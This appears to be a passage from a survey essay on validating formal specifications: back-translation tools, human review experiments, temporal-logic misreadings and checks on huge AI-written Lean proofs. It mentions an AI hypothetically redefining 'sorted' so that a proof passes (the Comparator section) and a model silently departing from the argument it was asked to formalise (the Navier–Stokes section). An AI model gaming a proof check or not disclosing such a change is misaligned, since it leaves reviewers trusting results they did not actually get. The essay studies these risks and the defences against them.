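A second version can also come from the specification itself. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model formalise a rule, translate it back into English, and formalise that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A separate language model measured how far each English translation had drifted from the original rule, and the drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed.

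The check is therefore somewhat informative, but it can miss the most important kind of mistake. Suppose a rule requires drivers to signal before turning left or right, and the first formalisation leaves out right turns. An accurate translation of that formalisation into English will leave them out too, and so will an accurate formalisation of the translation. The solver will report that the two formal versions agree. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions can agree without being faithful to the original.

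Comparing the English translation with the original request would catch the missing right turns. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a tool of the same name that works this way. One AI model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the request. Another model, the judge, reads the description and the request, but not the specification, and decides whether they state the same guarantees.

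In one example, the request is to remove the first element of an array and return the rest. The specification requires the result to equal a[0..a.Length - 1], which in Dafny means everything except the *last* element. The describing model describes this correctly, and the judge identifies the mismatch with the request. A model that had already read the request might have misread the specification as matching it. When the researchers showed the describing model the request, the share of faulty specifications the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

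### How well back-translation works

Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 rows, each pairing a request with a formal specification or theorem statement. Of these, 1,296 are in Lean, 920 in Isabelle, 656 in Rocq and 362 in Dafny. Most of the faulty rows come from deliberately damaging a good specification, and the rest come from damaging the request.

If all the good rows were untouched originals, a judge could score well just by noticing signs of editing. To prevent this, almost a third of the rows, 1,029, are harmless rewrites. A rewrite might join two clauses with "and" or add a condition that is always true. The specification still means the same thing, so the judge should accept it.

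A verifier would catch none of the 182 faulty Dafny rows. The benchmark's design requires them to pass verification, so this result doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

The main score averages two percentages: the share of good rows that the judge accepts and the share of faulty rows that it flags. Guessing would score about 50. The researchers compared claimcheck with a single model that sees both the request and the specification. They also gave that model the same advice as claimcheck's judge, a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch:

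| Language | Direct judgement | Direct, with advice | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

When both get the same advice, claimcheck leads the direct judge by 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly because it raises fewer false alarms. On Lean, however, claimcheck flagged 88.4 percent of the faulty rows and the direct judge flagged 95.9 percent, so claimcheck missed nearly three times as many faults. Someone who mainly worries about missing a bad specification might reasonably prefer the direct judge on Lean, despite its extra false alarms.

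The table's results use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, scored between 92.2 and 95.6 in a single call with the advice, and back-translation changed its scores by less than a point. The weaker DeepSeek-v4-pro improved from 55.2 to 82.2 on Lean with back-translation. These comparisons used a version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the specification. With Claude, that version had scored worse than the standard one. The standard version might still help Gemini a little, but Gemini's scores have little room to improve on this benchmark.

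Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study with a contrary result. In that study, back-translation scored 0.65 and direct judgement scored 0.85 on hand-labelled, AI-written Lean statements. The score combines false alarms and missed faults.

Parts of the benchmark are fairly easy. In Isabelle, 92 percent of the faulty rows simply state the opposite of the original theorem, as do 83 percent in Rocq. All the specifications are short enough to read in one go, unlike the flight guidance model or Arm's processor specification.

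### Faults that survive the comparison

An accurate English description of a specification can still hide a misreading. Suppose a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates", meaning that any number appearing more than once should be dropped entirely, but the specification keeps one copy of each. If a model writes that the program "removes duplicates", its description matches the request word for word. To reveal the misreading, the description would have to include what happens to repeated numbers, but the model has no information that this detail is in dispute.

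Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, give a Java example in which the request is to specify that, after an insertion at a valid position, the item at that position is the inserted one. Their tool, Monty, uses a model to compare a description of each candidate specification with the request, clause by clause. Of the candidates that were valid code, two got perfect scores, but one of these causes an error when the inserted item is null, Java's marker for "no object". The description was only that the item at the position "equals" the inserted one, which fits both candidates.

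The request itself can also be wrong. The benchmark for claimcheck includes a correct specification for swapping two numbers, paired with a request to copy the second number into the first. The judge should report a mismatch, but nothing in the two texts shows which is wrong. If the request and the specification contain the same mistake, there is no mismatch to report. The English requirement for the heading switch on the flight guidance system was too strong, and a faithful formalisation of it would have passed every comparison in this section.

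A person who relies on back-translation also reads an AI model's summary instead of the specification, and so may not understand the specification itself. The summary can contain errors of its own, and a short summary of a long specification has to leave out details. The reader cannot tell from the summary alone whether those details matter. The experiments with claimcheck used only AI judges, so they do not show how well people would spot a mismatch.

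When two plausible candidates remain, Monty lets the programmer choose between them without reading either formula. It presents a concrete case where the two differ, such as inserting a null item, and the programmer says whether the intended specification would hold there. Monty's full process raised the share of correct answers from 75 to 91.6 percent on one set of tasks with a fairly small model. But in those experiments, a program with access to the right specification answered in place of the programmer. A real programmer may never have thought about null items and would have to decide on the spot.

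## Independent review and how well people read specifications

Every check described so far eventually requires a person to judge something, such as whether a run is acceptable or which of two candidates is the intended one. Engineers have organised such judgements into formal reviews since the 1970s. A review depends on how well the reviewers read the specification, and most experiments on people reading formal specifications have had discouraging results.

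### Ways to organise a review

Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspection in 1976. A moderator leads a small team, typically the designer, the programmer who will write the code and a tester. The members study the document separately and then meet. One of them paraphrases it piece by piece while the others interrupt whenever they suspect an error. The team only records errors in the meeting; the author fixes them later, and the moderator checks the corrections.

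A reviewer can sit through such a meeting without having understood the document. David Parnas and David Weiss addressed this problem in *Active Design Reviews* (1985), which they illustrated with flight software for a US Navy aircraft. In an active review, the designers write questions that reviewers can answer only by using the document. For the airlock model whose outer door could open while the chamber was full of air, a reviewer could answer yes to "Are the conditions for opening the doors correct?" without checking them. An active review would instead ask the reviewer to list every state in which the outer door may open, and the list would have to include "both doors closed, pressure 100".

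On large or dangerous projects, the customer may hire a separate contractor to check the developer's work, a practice called independent verification and validation.

| | Formal inspection | Active design review | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Designer, programmer and tester, led by a moderator | Specialists, each on their own subject | A contractor who answers to the customer |
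| What they are given | The document and a checklist | The document and questions about it | Drafts of requirements, code and test plans |
| What they produce | A list of errors | Written answers | Reports on problems and risks |

### Four readings of one requirement

*Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications* (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1997) describes work with the team at Intermetrics that independently checked the International Space Station's software, while Boeing supervised the development. The station was to have over 45 flight computers and about 1.1 million lines of flight code. The checkers periodically received draft requirements in English and looked for unclear, inconsistent or missing ones. They could recommend that the developers rewrite a requirement or that the project track the problem.

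Independent checking has drawbacks. The checkers had less contact with the developers than they wanted, and drafts changed while they were analysing them. When a problem threatened the schedule, the customer was sometimes more inclined to believe the developer's assurances.

Easterbrook and Callahan tested how reliably people could formalise one requirement for when a computer should switch all the devices on a data bus to their backups. The requirement was a sentence of well over 100 words with, in outline, the form "if A, B, C or D, and either E or F". English has no rule for grouping such a list. A reader could think that any one of the first four conditions is enough, or that A and B must both hold together with C or D.

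Four people, two of them experts on the system, each turned the requirement into a table of conditions. All four had used such tables before, but they produced four different answers. After discussing the differences, the researchers settled on a version that matched none of the four, so if that version is right, all four people had misread the requirement.

Comparing separate tables exposed more disagreements than the researchers' earlier attempts to write one table together. The comparison covered only one, unusually convoluted requirement, so it doesn't give a general error rate, but it shows why a second reader should write down their interpretation before talking to the first.

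The researchers then combined six such tables and used a tool to check whether any situation called for two conflicting actions. They found such a situation for every pair of actions. But the independent team had already reported the underlying problem, and the developers issued a clearer draft before the analysis was finished. In this case the reviewers learned more from translating the requirements than from running the tool.

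### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people can easily interpret temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about time. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but their own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment.

They used signal temporal logic, in which "always" and "eventually" come with time limits. The setting was a game on a grid. The blue team must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each specification restricts the plans that the blue team may follow. Participants saw a map and a specification and chose one of three answers:

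- Valid: every plan that obeys the specification wins.
- Invalid: no plan can obey it.
- Invalid: some plan that obeys it loses.

A specification of the last kind is too weak. Suppose the blue player starts at home, has 30 steps, and must obey this rule:

eventually[0,30] at flag ∧ eventually[0,30] at home ∧ always[0,30] clear of red

The rule looks right, but the player is at home at step 0, which already satisfies the second part. The player may fetch the flag and never return. A better rule puts one "eventually" inside the other:

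eventually[0,15] (at flag ∧ eventually[0,15] at home) ∧ always[0,30] clear of red

Now the player must be at home at some point in the 15 steps after being at the flag.

Most of the 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT, and some were formal methods researchers. After a tutorial with practice questions, each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5 plus 67 cents per right answer, and the best scorer received another $25.

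Participants got 13.6 of the 30 right on average, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone choosing among the three answers at random would score 33 percent. The average participant did worse than someone who approved every specification without reading it, who would score about 50 percent because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

If everyone had the same 45 percent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about nine points. The observed standard deviation was larger, so some participants must have been considerably better than others.

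Participants tended to err towards approval. They judged valid specifications correctly more than half the time, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more than half the time. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan shows that the specification can be obeyed, but not that every plan it permits wins.

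Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Education was a significant factor in the main statistical model, but its correlation with scores was not significant when Siu and colleagues tested it separately. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

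Unfamiliar symbols were not the whole problem. Participants read specifications presented as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length and nesting of the formulas also made no significant difference, although all the formulas were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

These results don't give an error rate for professional review. The game was new to everyone, most participants were novices, and approving a losing plan had no bad consequences. Professional reviewers usually know their system and have more than a few minutes for each rule. The game also differs from validation in that its intent is easy to formalise. "The blue team wins" has an exact meaning, so a model checker could have answered every question. People are needed when nobody has managed to write the intent down, and reviewing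 a specification is probably harder in that case.

### Drawing runs before answering

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), Siu and four new colleagues tried to improve on these scores by having participants explore a specification before judging it. They used a simpler game, in which a player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red piece. Participants had only two answers to choose from, valid and invalid.

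One group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two first had to draw paths on the map, either three that obeyed the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
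| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time but made no significant difference to accuracy. All three groups beat the 50 percent expected from guessing. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 45 percent in the first experiment, but guessing was also easier with two possible answers instead of three. Whether a specification was valid did not significantly affect accuracy, so the tendency to approve did not clearly recur. The sample was small, at 55 people, and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight of them because they had stopped making an effort.

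In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the paths participants drew broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn permitted paths than people who rightly rejected it. Some participants therefore reached the right answer through a losing path that the specification forbade, while others drew three permitted winning paths and wrongly concluded that the specification was valid.

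One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

### Common misreadings

Linear temporal logic has the same "always" and "eventually" but normally without time limits. It also has "next", for the following moment, and "until". Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in slides for *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, give an example that many people would get wrong. The request is that a blue light turns on exactly once. A tempting formula is:

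eventually (on ∧ next always off)

It says that at some moment the light is on and from then on stays off. That describes the *last* time the light is on, and there may have been others before it. The formula on the slides rules those out:

off until (on ∧ next always off)

| The light at successive moments | Tempting formula | Formula on the slides |
|---|---|---|
| off, on, off, off, … | admitted | admitted |
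| on, off, on, off, off, … | admitted | rejected |
| off, on, on, on, … | rejected | rejected |

In the last row, the light comes on and stays on. It has arguably turned on exactly once, yet both formulas reject it. Whether they should depends on what the person asking for the light meant.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) collected such errors from students and researchers over two years. Two misreadings were especially common when people translated formulas into English.

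One misreading concerns "until". In the logic, "red until green" requires that green eventually comes on, but in everyday English, a guard who stays at the gate until relieved may never be relieved. In a class of 57 students, 26 answers missed this requirement, as did two answers from experienced researchers.

The other is an imagined "always". Take the formula:

red ⇒ next next next red

The specification requires only that if red is on at the first moment, it must be on three moments later. Many people think it applies whenever red is on. A reviewer who makes this mistake believes that the specification constrains the system forever, when it does not constrain a red light that first comes on at the second moment.

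Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the work to other groups, including people at a research symposium on temporal logic for AI. Here are the percentages of wrong answers from the two papers:

| Group | Putting a formula into English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23 | 47 |
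| 29 researchers | 15 | 28 |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24 | 47 |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 20 | 34 |
| 31 engineering students who had only read a textbook | 48 | 66 |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. In every row, though, writing was harder than reading. An author is therefore more likely to make a mistake than a reviewer is to misread the correct formula. This gives a reviewer a real chance of catching the mistake, if they don't make the same one. A missing "always" was the most common error in writing and was also common in reading, so a reviewer may well read the formula as if the missing word were there.

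Experiments on Z, an older specification language, found similar problems. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and others showed in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, especially when the formulas mentioned real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. In a later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course were right 89 percent of the time about symbols, 79 percent about implications and 63 percent about incomplete operations.

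### Ratings are not accuracy

Some researchers ask people to rate a specification instead of testing whether they understand it. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 17 graduate students rate specifications for 14 C functions. Each function had five specifications, four written by AI tools and one by people. The students scored each specification from 1 to 5 on how helpful it was for understanding the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

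The table shows each tool's second rating and its coverage. Coverage is the share of human-written clauses in the whole benchmark that the tool's specifications matched. The coverage figures are for the versions of the tools that used GPT-5.

| Source | Average rating | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 4.07 | 76% |
| Human-written | 3.95 | 100% by definition |

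The raters could tell very weak specifications from good ones. But they rated SpecGen's specifications as highly as the human-written ones, although SpecGen missed about 40 percent of the clauses across the benchmark. The gap may have been smaller for the 14 functions they saw, since Ma and colleagues chose functions for which every tool had produced something. Nobody planted errors in the specifications, so the ratings cannot show whether these students would have noticed one, and a missing clause may even make a specification more pleasant to read.

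The same caution applies to a study at the engineering company Bosch. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues surveyed 41 automotive engineers. The engineers found formal notation hard to understand and inconsistencies between specifications hard to identify, but most thought formal methods could make systems safer.

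Another 13 engineers, all familiar with formal methods, compared a model checker's raw counterexamples with versions that came with explanations. The explanations named the component at fault and highlighted the part of the specification that failed. Most of the engineers said they understood the explained version better and faster. The comparison relied on their own impressions and had no control group. Everyone also saw the raw version first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

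### How much several reviewers add

If one reviewer is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to use more. Suppose each reviewer has probability *p* of catching a flaw, independently of the others. Then all *k* reviewers miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵏ

For realistic values of *p*, take Li's experiment on reading specifications, in which students with an ordinary checklist found 27 percent of the known bugs and equally experienced students with specific questions found 42 percent. This is how often a flaw would escape everyone:

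| Reviewers | *p* = 0.27 | *p* = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 58% |
| 2 | 53% | 34% |
| 3 | 39% | 20% |
| 5 | 21% | 7% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.4% |

On these figures, three reviewers with good questions do about as well as five with a checklist.

But flaws are not equally easy to see. Suppose half of them are obvious, so that each reviewer catches them 80 percent of the time, and the other half are subtle, so that each reviewer catches them 4 percent of the time. The average is still 42 percent. Three reviewers now miss

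½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.96³ ≈ 45%

of the flaws, instead of 20 percent. Ten reviewers miss 33 percent, instead of 0.4 percent. They find nearly all the obvious flaws and then go on missing the same subtle ones. Whenever flaws differ in difficulty, the formula with the average *p* is too optimistic about a group of two or more.

Shared habits make some flaws hard for nearly everyone to notice. If most people imagine an "always" that isn't in a specification, most will miss the same flaw, just as some parts of a program are hard for nearly every programmer or AI model to write. The research on misreadings began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

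The formula also applies only if one objection is enough to stop a specification. A majority vote can catch far fewer bad specifications. If each reviewer has a 40 percent chance of rejecting a bad specification, a majority of three reviewers rejects it 35 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven only 25 percent. In the capture-the-flag experiment, most judgements of too-weak specifications were wrong, so a majority vote would usually have approved them.

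Acting on every objection also means acting on false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a good specification 10 percent of the time, five reviewers will raise at least one false alarm about 41 percent of the time. A sensible compromise is to ask an objector for a specific run that the specification allows but nobody should want. Software can confirm that the specification allows the run, as it did for one of the groups that drew paths, so the other reviewers only have to judge whether the run is acceptable.

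### What helps reviewers

Asking readers specific questions has the best experimental support, from Li's experiment. Drawing paths in the game also forced people to use the specification, but it didn't help significantly. A plausible reason is that Li's questions directed readers to each part of the specification in turn, while the game let people draw whichever winning paths came to mind. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software find edge cases and show them to the reviewer.

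Examples are easier to judge than formulas. At the symposium, people were wrong about 8 percent of the time when judging whether a particular run satisfied a formula, compared with 20 percent when describing a formula in English. Greenman and Saarinen's group suggests asking readers for one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Their example is a formula saying that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next moment and on again at the one after. Eight people said this meant that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Nobody has yet tested whether asking for the two extra examples prevents such mistakes.

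Another approach avoids showing people formulas at all. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program works out the specification by asking a "teacher" to label runs as acceptable or not and to answer questions in ordinary language. It identified every target specification in its benchmark with few questions. The method's success with people would depend on how often they label runs wrongly.

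Organisers can also measure a review by planting errors beforehand. Suppose they plant 20, and the reviewers find 16 of them and 8 genuine errors. If planted and genuine errors are equally easy to spot, the reviewers have found about 80 percent of each, so there were about 10 genuine errors and about 2 remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are simple slips and the genuine ones are missing requirements. Planting errors might also counteract the tendency to approve, because reviewers would know that something is wrong, but none of these experiments tested that.

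Better notation can prevent particular misreadings. One language used "after" for "at the next moment", and students took it in its everyday sense. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" for a later class and found some evidence that this helped. In the space station project, tables of conditions made disagreements easy to locate, and the developers began to use them where reviewers had struggled with the English. But changing the format does not reliably prevent misreading, as the English versions in the capture-the-flag experiment showed.

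People can also practise with the online tutor that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built, which the slides on the blue light describe. It offers wrong answers based on known misconceptions, so a wrong choice suggests what the learner has misunderstood. It then compares the chosen formula with the right one by showing a run that satisfies only one of them. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 percent of them wrong, most often because of a missing or imagined "always". Prasad and colleagues do not report whether users improved.

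Some indirect evidence suggests that teaching works. In an earlier test, students on an advanced course about programs that plan their own actions answered 92 percent of the questions correctly after a lecture on temporal logic. Engineering students took a slightly improved version of the test after reading a textbook, trying some introductory questions and attending a lecture. They still got 39 percent of the descriptions and 63 percent of the written formulas wrong. The advanced students had chosen a course built around this logic, so the lecture probably accounts for only part of the difference.

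## Checking what AI-written mathematical proofs have proved

In 2026 AI systems began to write formal proofs far too long for anyone to read. This made mathematics the largest trial so far of the idea that people need to read only a theorem's statement and can leave the rest to a machine. In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Langley (2026) writes that in theory, once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters. Langley adds that in practice people may have to repair a proof when the code it covers changes, and that a complicated proof can use up the checking computer's memory.

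Formal proofs have suddenly become much longer. A team led by the mathematician Thomas Hales needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres. Hales gives the length of that formal proof as about 500,000 lines in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a 43.1-million-line proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original human proof at roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians.

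### What people still have to read

The headline statement of a formal proof consists of the sentence it proves and every definition that sentence depends on. If the sentence mentions prime numbers, a reader has to find out how the file defines "prime", then how it defines each term in that definition, and so on. In practice, readers stop when they reach Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Hales counts over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. In a post on Xena, Buzzard treats Mathlib as trustworthy because human experts check its contents carefully.

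The amount of reading therefore depends on how much a statement needs beyond Mathlib:

| Theorem | Lines in the formal proof | Lines to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | a few |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | about 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | none, since it is still open | over 10,000 |

Fermat's Last Theorem is ideal for this kind of check because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A reader can judge a formal version in minutes, although it is easy to forget to exclude zero when writing one.

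A contributor has proposed a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, for a collection of formal conjectures run by Google DeepMind. The statement is long because the contributor had to supply several concepts that Mathlib still lacks. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so there is no indirect evidence that the statement is right.

According to Buzzard, the file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. Only 5,600 of those lines, which contain the definitions, affect what the statement means. Axiom's proof is about 7,700 times as long. Someone who read 100 lines an hour would finish the 5,600 lines in 56 hours, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no infinite family.

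### Fixing the statement in a separate file

Reading the statement helps only if the proof proves that statement. Suppose an AI system has to prove a theorem that says a program's output is sorted. The AI could write a file that defines "sorted" so that every list counts as sorted. The theorem would have the expected wording, Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who knew the usual meaning of "sorted" would have no reason to be suspicious.

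A tool called Comparator guards against this by keeping the statement and the proof apart:

1. Someone writes a challenge file that contains the definitions and the theorem but no proof.
2. The AI writes a solution file that contains a theorem of the same name, with a proof.
3. Comparator checks that the theorem and the definitions under it are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it.

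In the sorting example, Comparator would reject the solution because its definition of "sorted" differs from the one in the challenge. According to the instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, users themselves list the theorems and axioms, and can also require that a second kernel accept the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

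With Comparator, people have to read only the challenge file and what it imports. But someone still has to get that file right, and Comparator doesn't help with this. One of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Buzzard found that the theorem in its challenge file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture, so Comparator could confirm only the corollary.

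The question of whether people or AI should write the challenge had come up two years earlier. In *The state of finite simple groups*, Wu (2024) asked other Lean users how far they had come in defining the groups on the classification's list. Johan Commelin, who had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, replied that people should write the statement by hand even if AI wrote the proofs. In the end, AI also generated the library that contains the statement.

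### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard wrote the post in November 2026, after OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. It recommends asking four questions before believing that Lean has checked a theorem:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the axioms it should?
- Does a second kernel accept it?

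OpenAI's papers often failed the check that the Lean statement matches the paper's. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalisations before they were complete. But a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem whenever there was Lean code would have been wrong about one time in eight. Buzzard knew of no reason to expect the other checks to fail, but for many of the papers nobody had yet carried out all of them.

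Compiling the code is the mechanical part of checking a proof, but few outsiders can do it for a proof as large as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at that proof, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A proof can assume what it is supposed to prove, so it matters which axioms it relies on. Lean can list a theorem's axioms, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. An unfamiliar axiom on the list is a warning, though a change in the list may be harmless. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a report on 26 Lean files published by a small personal website, found that Lean listed an extra standard axiom for eight theorems after an upgrade, though their meaning had not changed.

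A second kernel protects against bugs in the first only if it rejects the false proofs they let through. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar exploited a kernel bug to "refute" the Collatz conjecture. Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted the false proof. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

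Lean's developers have since added more kernels, including con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, supervised by con-leche's creator, Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not bugs in the compiler that builds it. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how people turned to con-leche that November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

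Six kernels accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, yet thirteen statements on the website still claimed more than the files proved.

### What the classification's proof shows about its statement

Nobody is known to have checked the 5,600 lines of definitions, so confidence in them depends heavily on Buzzard's argument that the proof itself is the best evidence that they are correct.

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two of them in a row gives another one in the collection, and each can be undone. Finite groups break down into factors that can't be broken down further, called finite simple groups. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues present the classification theorem as the statement that *every finite simple group is on a certain list*. The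 list has 18 infinite families and the 26 sporadic groups.

The same kind of theorem is easier to follow for groups with fewer than 100 elements. The only simple ones are the cyclic groups of prime order, which are the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of corners, and one group with 60 elements, the alternating group on five symbols. Here is what happens when someone writes the list in different ways:

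| List in the statement | Mistake | Is the theorem still true? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups on 5 or more symbols | none | yes |
| The same, but alternating groups on 6 or more | leaves out the group with 60 elements | no |
| The same, but alternating groups on 4 or more | adds a group with 12 elements that is not simple | yes |
| Cyclic groups of any order, alternating groups on 5 or more | adds many groups that are not simple | yes |
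| All finite simple groups | repeats the theorem's own condition | yes, trivially |

Of these four mistakes, a proof rules out only the missing group.

A mistake in the definition of one sporadic group is likely to show up, which supports Buzzard's remark. Suppose the entry for M11, the smallest of these groups, accidentally described some other group. The list would then contain a surplus group, but it would also lack the real M11, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist.

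Surplus entries are more likely in the infinite families, because an author can give the parameters too wide a range. The groups PSLₙ(*q*), built from *n*-by-*n* matrices over a number system with *q* elements, are simple except when *n* = 2 and *q* is 2 or 3. If an author forgot these two exceptions, the theorem would still be true. This would do little harm, because mathematicians usually apply the classification by checking each entry on the list, and they would have only two more to check. A very broad surplus entry, however, would make the theorem useless.

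Labels can also be wrong. If someone swapped the definitions of M11 and M12, the list would still contain the same groups, and the proof would still hold.

As part of the remedy, Commelin suggested in the 2024 discussion that someone also prove the other half of the classification, that every group on the list is simple. Wu added that someone should prove each group finite too. Together these proofs would rule out entries that are not finite simple groups, but they would not expose the swap or a list whose only entry is "all finite simple groups".

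Proving how many elements each group has would expose the swap, because M11 has 7,920 and M12 has 95,040. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs the groups in eight infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups from concrete objects, such as codes or lattices, and proves that each group is simple and how many elements it has.

Assuming the classification, the number of elements in a finite simple group identifies the group, except for one pair of groups with 20,160 elements each and two families that share many of their sizes. So proving that a definition gives a simple group with 7,920 elements shows that the group is M11. This reasoning relies on the human version of the classification, which is acceptable here because the question is whether the Lean definitions match that version.

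But Höhn's atlas uses its own definitions, so it does not check Tau Ceti's. Someone would have to prove in Lean that the two libraries' versions of each group are the same, which would amount to comparing two separately written specifications. The atlas also lacks 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Höhn mentions another online collection that reports similar proofs for 14 sporadic groups, including two that the atlas lacks. Even if both collections are right, they leave out nine sporadic groups, including some of the hardest to construct.

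### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It proved that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the solution to the equations breaks down after a finite time. It published both a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean proof. It did the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

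Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code and concluded that the code does not check the paper's argument, because the two proofs take different routes. They accept that the code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong.

They illustrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model used the correct one without saying so, and Lean accepted the result, so the claim has a formal proof even though the written proof is wrong.

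Two of the differences they found in the Navier–Stokes material are:

- One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a solution by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5. Both arguments add up an infinite series, but the Lean version relies on a helper result that demands faster convergence and so uses up one more derivative.
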